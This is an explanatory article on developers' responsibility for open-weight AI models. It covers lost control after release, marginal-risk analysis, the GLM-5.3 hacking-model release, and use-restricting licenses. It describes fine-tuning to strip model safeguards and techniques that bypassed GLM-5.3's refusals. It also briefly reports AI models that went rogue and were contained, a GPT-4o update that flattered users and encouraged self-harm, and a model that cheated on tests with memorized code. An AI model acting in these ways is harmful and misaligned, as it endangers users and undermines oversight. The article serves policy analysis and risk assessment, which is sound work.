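# Open-weight developers' responsibility for the downstream use of released models

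## What a developer gives up by releasing model weights

Responsibility for open-weight AI models concerns what a developer owes for uses of its model that it did not choose and cannot see. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The developer, the organization that trains a model and first releases it, can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. A model whose weights are published this way is open-weight, and downstream use is everything others then do with the weights, including changing them and passing them on.

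With a closed model, every request runs on machines that the developer controls. The developer can log and screen requests, close the accounts of customers who break the rules, and replace the model with a better one. An open-weight model runs wherever its new holder likes, so the developer loses these controls over released copies. A model can have open weights without being open in other respects. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing information matters to anyone who wants to audit or rebuild a model, but it hardly hinders someone who wants to alter one, since that takes only the weights.

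Altering a model also takes fewer resources than making one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that fewer than 100 examples can undo some of the methods developers use to make a model resist harmful modification. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A model altered by fine-tuning is a derivative model, and the person or organization that makes it is an adapter.

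### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues listed five ways open models differ from closed ones. Each difference takes away a means of control from the developer, and most also produce a benefit.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model. It can set conditions on who may download the weights, but these do little to stop them from spreading. In 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA 1 soon circulated beyond the researchers Meta had approved. In exchange for this loss of control, outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine the model itself rather than only its answers, and small firms can build on it without training their own. But the largest open models need expensive hardware, which limits who can use them in practice and is one reason companies that run models for others matter so much.

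Greater customizability means the developer gives up final control over how the model behaves. Adapters can fine-tune a model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of open text models that had been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to disable safeguards too, but there the developer at least sets the limits of the service. The benefit of giving up this control is that more people get to decide what counts as acceptable behavior. Kapoor and colleagues consider this an important benefit because a handful of companies would otherwise decide for everyone. Customizability also serves people whom the market neglects. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster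 that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

When people run a model locally, the developer can't enforce safeguards that sit outside it. Developers of closed models commonly filter inputs and outputs. A developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them off. Local use also benefits hospitals and banks, which can use the model without sending confidential records to another company. It also helps farmers in East Africa who, in another of Mozilla's examples, photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal.

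The fourth and starkest property is that released weights cannot be recalled. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working. Permanence also has benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as a benefit of open weights that providers cannot change or withdraw a model on which others depend. Permanence also helps scientists, who cannot repeat an experiment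 on a closed model once its developer has retired it.

Finally, the developer cannot monitor use. By default it sees neither the requests nor the answers, so it cannot spot fraudsters, and it loses the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. None of the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues list depends directly on this lack of monitoring. It does give users privacy, but this protects fraudsters as well as hospitals.

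These losses all begin at release, and until then the developer decides what the model learns. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing a model's refusals is easier than adding a capability it never acquired, so most of a developer's direct control over an open model lies in deciding what it learns and whether to release it.

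### From developer to user

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, reached programmers in modified form through another company's product. Moonshot published the model's weights under a license that permits commercial use, VentureBeat reported. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, trained the model further and launched the result in its product as Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor did this on the platform of Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

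Moonshot developed the original model and wrote its license. It knew of Cursor's work because of the partnership. If another company downloaded the weights and adapted them on its own, Moonshot would have no partnership through which to learn of the work and could do little to stop it.

Cursor adapted the model, so it knew what it had added in training and could test the new version before anyone used it. It could also have decided not to launch it.

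Fireworks is a host, a platform that stores weights for download or runs models for others. A host that runs models knows which ones its customers use, and can watch for abuse or cut a customer off. Volume limits how closely it can watch. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Fireworks' traffic at over 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per day, which only automated checks could cover. A host that only stores files can take a file down, but it can't see how people use the copies they already have.

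Cursor both adapted the model and built the application. The company that builds an application is closest to the model's actual use and can record requests, add filters suited to its product, take complaints and suspend accounts.

Users see their own requests and the answers, and they decide what to do with them, but they may know very little about the underlying model. Cursor's launch materials for Composer 2 did not name Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

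*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) considers the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen such material out of its training data, the adapter can add filters, the host can remove models built for the purpose, and the application builder can detect abuse and let people report it. Social media platforms can limit the spread of the images. But one person with a good computer may be adapter, application builder and user at once. The safeguards at those stages are then lost, leaving only what the developer did before release, what hosts do about the files they offer, and what platforms do afterwards.

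### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about the downstream use of released models use "responsible" in at least three senses, and a developer can meet its responsibility in one sense but not in another.

A party's duty to prevent future harm depends on what it is able to do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued that rules making developers responsible for downstream use are very hard, perhaps impossible, for open developers to meet, since these developers can barely monitor or prohibit anything after release. This is sound as a claim about what developers can do by then, but they chose to give up those means of control. The argument does not remove their duty to take care in making that decision and in everything they did before it.

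Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment after harm occurs. A legislature may place it on a party that could not have prevented the particular harm, for example because that party profited or can best afford insurance. Whether a developer could have stopped a misuse is therefore relevant to liability but does not decide it.

The remaining sense of responsibility is an obligation to explain and answer for what one did. A developer must state which precautions it took, which it left to others, and why. Kapoor and colleagues recommended this because they found no settled norms for dividing safety work between the developer of an open model and its users. Unlike prevention, answering requires no control over the weights, so releasing them is no excuse for neglecting it. But people must be able to find out whom to ask. Casper and colleagues observed that open models are often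 modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable. Cursor's silence about its use of Kimi is a mild example. Moonshot had authorized the use, but Cursor's customers could not know whose training choices they were relying on.

The kind of harm matters as much as the sense of responsibility. A single serious misuse, such as a break-in at a power company, has a perpetrator and a victim, and we can at least ask whether the perpetrator would have succeeded without the model. Aggregate harm builds up from many uses, even if no single use looks decisive. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Each image is a grave wrong in itself, but the scale of the problem comes from many people modifying and using the models,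 and no single investigation will reach them all.

Aggregate harm can come even from uses that everyone permits. If thousands of applications use one model, they may all fail in the same way at the same time, a problem Kapoor and colleagues discuss as monoculture. They expect open models to reduce it, because people who adapt the models can make their versions differ. This seems right only if they change the faulty part; an unnoticed flaw in a popular open model will pass into its derivatives. Such harm is also hard to measure once weights are public, since nobody has a full count of the uses. Some critics argue that open release spreads harm for which nobody can be held accountable.

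### Open-weight models in late 2026

These questions matter more because open models are capable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observed in September that most of the capable open models were Chinese, and named the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

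*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, which shows no steady trend. The true lag could be greater, because closed developers may have had equally strong models in private before then.

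Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. AISI estimated in July that leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards.

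*Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by Village, which sells market data, found that an open model was the best buy at 3% of price points in October, down from 41% in June. If that holds, the case for openness will depend less on price and more on privacy, permanence and the freedom to modify the model, which a cheaper closed model does not offer.

To release model weights responsibly, a developer must judge the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing technology and already available models make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step analysis for this. The developer must also set terms of use, for instance through a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which restricts certain uses and requires adapters to pass the restrictions on with their derivative models. And it must work out with adapters, hosts and users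 who will take on the duties it can no longer perform.

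## Assessing the risk a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release, once defenders have responded to it, minus the expected harm at the baseline, which is the world without the release. Both amounts are for one named threat over the same period. Marginal risk depends on what attackers already had as well as on the model's capability, so a mediocre model that is the first of its kind can add more risk than a very capable one whose equal was already available to them. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

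Language models seem to pose much less biological risk when compared with the internet than when judged by their answers alone. Kapoor and colleagues noted that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but that the same information was on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

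In practice, nobody can measure R₀ or R₁ with much precision. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure, adapted from computer security, in which analysts write down the basis for each estimate.

### The six steps

They applied it to two threats: automated searches for software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break in) and altered sexual images of real people made without their consent.

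1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, since writing malware and finding vulnerabilities need separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had tools that search for flaws automatically, and they need only one flaw while defenders must worry about all of them. Image forgers had Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had turned out more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
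3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models. Companies layer their security and pay people who report flaws. Online platforms take down known images, and a nonprofit coordinates the takedowns.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability searches with an open model. For images they found several real incidents. Adapters could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and people with no expertise could then use it.
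5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against whatever is new. Defenders can run the same vulnerability searches on their own software and fix what they find. Image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, although platforms can still act against models tailored for abuse and against the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The cybersecurity analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense.

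In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk through automated vulnerability detection and considerable risk through non-consensual sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They argued that these studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

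That is fair, but a failure to demonstrate added risk does not show that the added risk is low. The framework's assessment of vulnerability detection relied partly on the fact that its authors knew of no successful misuse. The framework also does not settle who has to produce the evidence, which matters a great deal because a developer cannot reverse a release.

The paper acknowledges other limits. The procedure gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, or against what society loses if the developer keeps the weights. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It can show that model developers and social media platforms need to coordinate, but it can't make them do so. Some of the authors worked for organizations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, or for Hugging Face, which hosts such models. The paper states that the views are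 the authors' own, and its finding on sexual images counts against open releases.

### Measuring the worst case before release

The six steps include looking for evidence of added risk, but they don't include a method for producing that evidence when nobody outside the developer has used the model yet. OpenAI tried one method in August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a capable attacker would and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

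They then compared the altered models with closed and open ones. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

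The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about marginal risk than it appears. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, behind its filters, so a criminal who obtained gpt-oss could have gained something even though o3 was the better model. The comparison with other open models comes closer to R₀, because attackers could already download those models. Neither comparison measures harm, which also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and what would stop them. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product with the techniques available that summer, and someone who modifies the same weights later may get more out of them.

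Still, testing the altered model is clearly better than testing the model as shipped, and others have taken up the idea. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such tests a necessary step before an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. Z.ai had by then made the most disputed open release of the year.

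### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, which the company had trained it to do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments before release. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which sets almost no conditions on use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

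The threat to analyze is an attacker who uses the model to build working attacks on widely used software. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), so it needs powerful hardware, which rules out many casual criminals. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

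The baseline for existing risk is the best open model before GLM-5.3, which was probably its predecessor GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to trusted defenders since April. According to Anthropic's report on the rival model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), those defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start counts as one of the existing defenses.

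There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 added something to what was freely available. Anthropic counted the working exploits (programs that turn a flaw into a break-in) that each model produced for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. A score of 4% is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic said it had, but the result points in the same direction as the other test.

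Fasano and colleagues also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never got past those of the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because it sells closed models and its report supports the case for keeping models closed. An October article on newsroomamerica.com, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), describes the report as part of a public quarrel between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favors caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models.

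Others reached similar findings about the model's abilities, though. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic published and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model. The lack of refusals also gives some support to Anthropic's complaint about the safeguards.

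Anthropic acknowledged that defenders also gained from the model. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). In July, Hugging Face had used the older GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI models (Shen, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). But finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix, and two weeks is a short time to do both.

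Some of the measurements are also less reliable than they look. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on code memorized from its training data in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. It may therefore do worse on software that was not in that data.

### What happened after the release

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the warnings had not come true. As Blanco (2026) summarized his argument in *GLM-5.3*, more than a month after the weights appeared, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert also suggested that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

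This challenge is useful because answering it requires the people giving the warnings to say what they expect to happen, and when. But a lack of attacks attributed to released models is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. An attacker who runs a model on private machines leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may be unable to tell which model was used in a break-in. A rise in total attacks would be easier to detect, though harder to attribute to any one release.

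Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", followed, along with reports of more hacks. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument, but admitted to being nervous about it and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming. These events are weak evidence for either side. A surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, and closed models find flaws too. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

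### Three release zones

Z.ai published its general view of such decisions in November, in the framework with Concordia AI. The framework includes a rule for turning an estimate of risk into a decision, which Kapoor and colleagues left out. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model and for versions others may make of it, including ones without safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only hosts, users and the rest of society can still respond.

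Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. Partners got access first, then a broader group, and the full weights were released once evaluations were complete. This staging gained time, but they also write that access restrictions become obsolete once the weights are public, leaving only whatever protection training put into the weights. Publishing the full weights therefore makes sense only if the developer considers the unprotected model acceptable, which is the green-zone test. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If the safeguards fail as easily as Anthropic found, Z.ai needed to show that the model was acceptable without them.

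### Which baseline?

Much of the disagreement over GLM-5.3 comes from people measuring its added risk against different baselines. The model was a large step up from GLM-5.2 but added no ability that Mythos Preview lacked. Attackers could not get Mythos Preview, though, so for this threat it affects the baseline, R₀, only through the flaws that defenders had already used it to find.

This is a problem for one part of Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework, which recommends the heaviest scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardized tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. A model can trail the best closed models by many months and still far surpass anything attackers can use without supervision. The framework also recommends treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, which seems the sounder principle.

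A developer can also compare full release with offering the same model through its own service. Kapoor and colleagues suggested this baseline and warned against assuming that the service is safe, since its safeguards may fail too. This is probably the most useful comparison for developers, because they can choose either option. It also shows what defenders who want to run the model on their own machines would lose without a full release.

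The hardest baseline to assess is a future in which someone else releases an equal model anyway. A writer at Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen their defenses instead. That may be good advice for governments, but a developer who uses it to justify a release has to say who else would release an equal model, and when. The lag AISI measured in July was based on open models from two companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a rival was plausible. Even so, releasing first can add harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release leads to two extra serious break-ins a month, and that a competitor would have published an equal model four months later. The first release would then add eight break-ins and give defenders four months less to prepare.

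Every competitor can also use the excuse that someone else would release a similar model anyway. If five companies are each about to publish similar weights, each can truthfully say that its own release changes almost nothing, and nobody is left to account for a large combined change. A company that expects its rivals to publish also has one less reason to wait, and its own release then gives them the same excuse. The prediction that someone else would publish can therefore be correct and still be a poor defense for a company that helped make it true.

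### Small additions that pile up

A baseline that includes all the models already available rises with every release. In an invented example, a rule permits any release that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 5%. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 3% over the level before them, all ten pass, but together they raise the original risk by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If the rule measured from the original risk instead, the second release would already break the limit, because it would bring the total increase to about 6.1%.

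Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the threshold at which they should release. The review would also have to count improvements in defense, because defenders who keep pace can hold down the total risk. A developer that looks only at its own models would miss most of a trend spread across ten releases from ten companies. Public bodies such as AISI and CAISI can see more of the trend because they test models from many developers, but they often report late. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, and Z.ai announced its successor about five weeks after that.

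A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it holds the tenth developer responsible for risk that the first nine created and that would remain if the tenth kept its weights private. It therefore makes sense to use both baselines. The moving one measures the risk that one developer's decision adds, and the fixed one shows whether the total risk is more than society should accept. If it is, a developer whose own contribution is small may still have good reason to hold back, and governments have reason to set a common limit, since no single company can bring the total down alone.

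## Restricting use through the license

A developer that releases a model's weights can still attach conditions to them. Traditional open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not limit what people use the work for, but a license can include behavioral-use clauses, which forbid or require particular uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued that AI developers should adopt such clauses. Most of its authors belonged to the initiative that drafts Responsible AI Licenses.

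Contractor and colleagues objected that nobody outside an organization could make it follow ethical guidelines. Companies and institutes had published many sets of guidelines (one survey covered 84), and critics suspected some of these organizations of "ethics washing", or looking ethical without changing anything. Laws are binding, but they come slowly. A developer could also keep its model private, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2, but then others couldn't build with it. Contractor and colleagues saw licensing as a way to share the model and still have some say over its use.

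### From a principle to a clause

Through a license, someone who holds rights in a work (the licensor) gives someone else (the licensee) permission to use it, and sets out what the permission covers and what restrictions apply. If the licensee ignores a restriction, the licensor could claim breach of contract, because the licensee broke a promise, and infringement, because the licensee used protected work in a way the owner had not permitted. A contract claim requires an agreement between the two sides, but an infringement claim can be brought against someone who never agreed to the license, provided the licensor owns a right in the weights.

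Contractor and colleagues based some of their draft clauses on models' documented limits. According to its documentation, one weather forecasting model was trained on data from the northeastern United States and performed very poorly elsewhere. Their clause therefore bars the licensee from using it to predict weather outside that region, which could matter a great deal if someone relied on the forecasts for storm evacuations. It is a good clause because anyone can tell which place a forecast covers.

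Other clauses came from ethical principles. The Montreal Declaration, a set of AI principles, says that AI must not imitate or alter a person's appearance or voice to damage their reputation or manipulate others. The matching clause forbids the licensee to use the technology in applications that imitate or alter a person's likeness or voice "in order to damage his/her reputation". The licensee thus promises to follow what was only a general principle, although a court would have to judge whether damaging someone's reputation was the licensee's purpose.

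A widely copied software license associated with the data format JSON requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". This clause is too vague because it names no act that a licensor could point to in court. Contractor and colleagues pointed out that most users can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. One of their own example clauses, a ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", isn't much better, since a government and its opponents will rarely agree on what it covers.

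### Three questions for BLOOM's license

BLOOM is a multilingual language model made by BigScience, a large research collaboration. Its license (BigScience, 2022) forbids thirteen kinds of use, including breaking the law, harassing or impersonating people, giving medical advice, and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. The license is an OpenRAIL, a type that lets people otherwise use, change and redistribute the model freely, provided they pass the restrictions on.

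Contractor and colleagues advised licensors to ask how they would detect a violation, what the consequences would be, and how they could enforce the terms. BLOOM's license is weak on detection, as it requires neither annual audits nor regular reports, either of which they had suggested for uses that are hard to spot. A victim might report a harassing message, but the message would not show which model wrote it. Software can scan a project for a restricted model, but McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, warned that such scans may not reveal how people use the model.

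Violators also face few consequences. The sample license in the 2022 paper lets the licensor end the agreement and demand that the violator destroy every copy, but BLOOM's license has no such provision. Although it reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, BigScience cannot do either to a copy on somebody else's machine, so its only remaining option is a lawsuit.

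It is unclear who would sue to enforce the license. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to a later version of BLOOM's license with nearly the same terms, says that enforcement is at the licensor's discretion. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", not a company with a legal department. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the restrictions in their own terms as "an enforceable provision", but Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, asked in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* who could enforce it. Suppose a company improves the model and one of the company's users harasses someone. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company had to. Mitchell suggested that a stronger license would require anyone who adapts the model to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer, and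 would let the people harmed sue.

### Following a clause downstream

The sixth restriction in BLOOM's license forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". In August 2022 BigScience published a general version of the license for any AI model, with the same wording. The license for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adapted that version and kept the harassment clause. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion must therefore include the clause in the new model's terms and require users to comply. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is meant for such derivatives, and its section of prohibited uses is designed to be compatible with Stable Diffusion's license.

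BigScience had extended its clause against impersonation to cover deepfakes made without consent. According to the RAIL Initiative, the license adapted for Stable Diffusion dropped this clause, along with a duty to disclose that content is machine-generated. As an image generator, Stable Diffusion is far better suited to making deepfakes than BLOOM. Dropping the clause broke no rule, because the duty to pass restrictions on applies to people who reuse the model, and Stable Diffusion's developers had reused only the text of the license.

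Meta and Google similarly restrict use through their own terms. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 incorporates an acceptable-use policy that forbids facilitating harassment. Google's terms for Gemma, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

### How many models carry use clauses

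McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted licenses on Hugging Face in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. Among model repositories that had a license, the share with a Responsible AI License (RAIL) rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. But RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

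The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues covered 1.7 million repositories and reported figures of 12.1% for RAILs and 61.5% for open-source licenses. Only about 650,000 of the repositories (38%) had any license, so these cannot be percentages of the full 1.7 million. As shares of the licensed repositories, they imply about 79,000 RAILs, or less than 5% of the whole collection. If the two studies counted RAILs the same way, the number of RAILs nearly doubled in sixteen months while their share halved. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number.

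Counting repositories also gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted downloads instead and found that licenses permitting any use were losing share, mainly to licenses with acceptable-use policies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licenses with such policies on 17.8% of the models it examined, and Gemma's separate policy on another 3.4%.

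The licenses for BLOOM, Llama, Gemma, Falcon and DeepSeek-V3 have use clauses, while McDuff and colleagues listed Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as families without them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows the same division for particular versions. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 carry use policies, while Mistral 7B and most of the Qwen2.5 models the paper used are under Apache 2.0. GLM-5.3, under the MIT license, also has no use clauses. Checking each version is safer than relying on the family name, because developers sometimes change their terms. DeepSeek dropped its use clauses when it released R1 under the MIT license, and Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and back again.

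Part of the resistance comes from the open-source movement, whose definition of an open-source license rules out discrimination against any field of endeavor. A RAIL discriminates in this way, so it is not an open-source license, even if people share the model freely. Version 3 of the GPL, a common open-source license, also forbids extra restrictions, so nobody can add use clauses to work released under it. Sonar, a software company, published a lawyer's analysis noting that each project can write its own list of forbidden uses, and it may be unclear whether models with different lists can be combined.

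Supporters of use restrictions reply that a worried developer might otherwise release nothing. A project can also combine open-source and restricted licenses, as BigScience did when it put the resources used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0 and restricted only the model. To limit the confusion caused by differing lists of restrictions, McDuff and colleagues built a generator that assembles licenses from standard clauses. People made 308 licenses with it in fourteen months, but about half of the users customized the clauses, so the restrictions still vary between licenses.

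### Do the restrictions survive?

A fine-tuned model usually keeps the original's abilities, but it keeps the original's license only if the person who adapted it restates the terms. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often use restrictions remain visible. They recorded 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and their source models. They used a program to search the license texts for use restrictions. On a test set of 200 licenses, 96% of those it flagged were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. The researchers started from 1,916 original models with use restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A step could be fine-tuning a model, merging models, or compressing one to run on smaller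 machines.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Xu and colleagues also estimated how many descendants had enough public evidence to determine their status. Only 38% did after one step. The figure stayed around half for the next three steps and dropped to 9% at the seventh, the first time it was below the 20% threshold the researchers had set. They call this seven-step limit the "governance horizon". The 38% figure at the first step seems more worrying than the seven-step limit, because most derivatives are only a few steps from the original.

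A developer who adapts a model and leaves out its restrictions does not cancel them, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Their study measured what the public record shows and did not count misuse. But users can hardly be expected to obey a restriction they don't see, and a wrong label can be worse than none. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) identified 119,898 models, about 13.2% of those it analyzed, that failed to carry over restrictive terms from an earlier model. One derivative of Llama 3 was labeled Apache 2.0, a license that allows use for any purpose.

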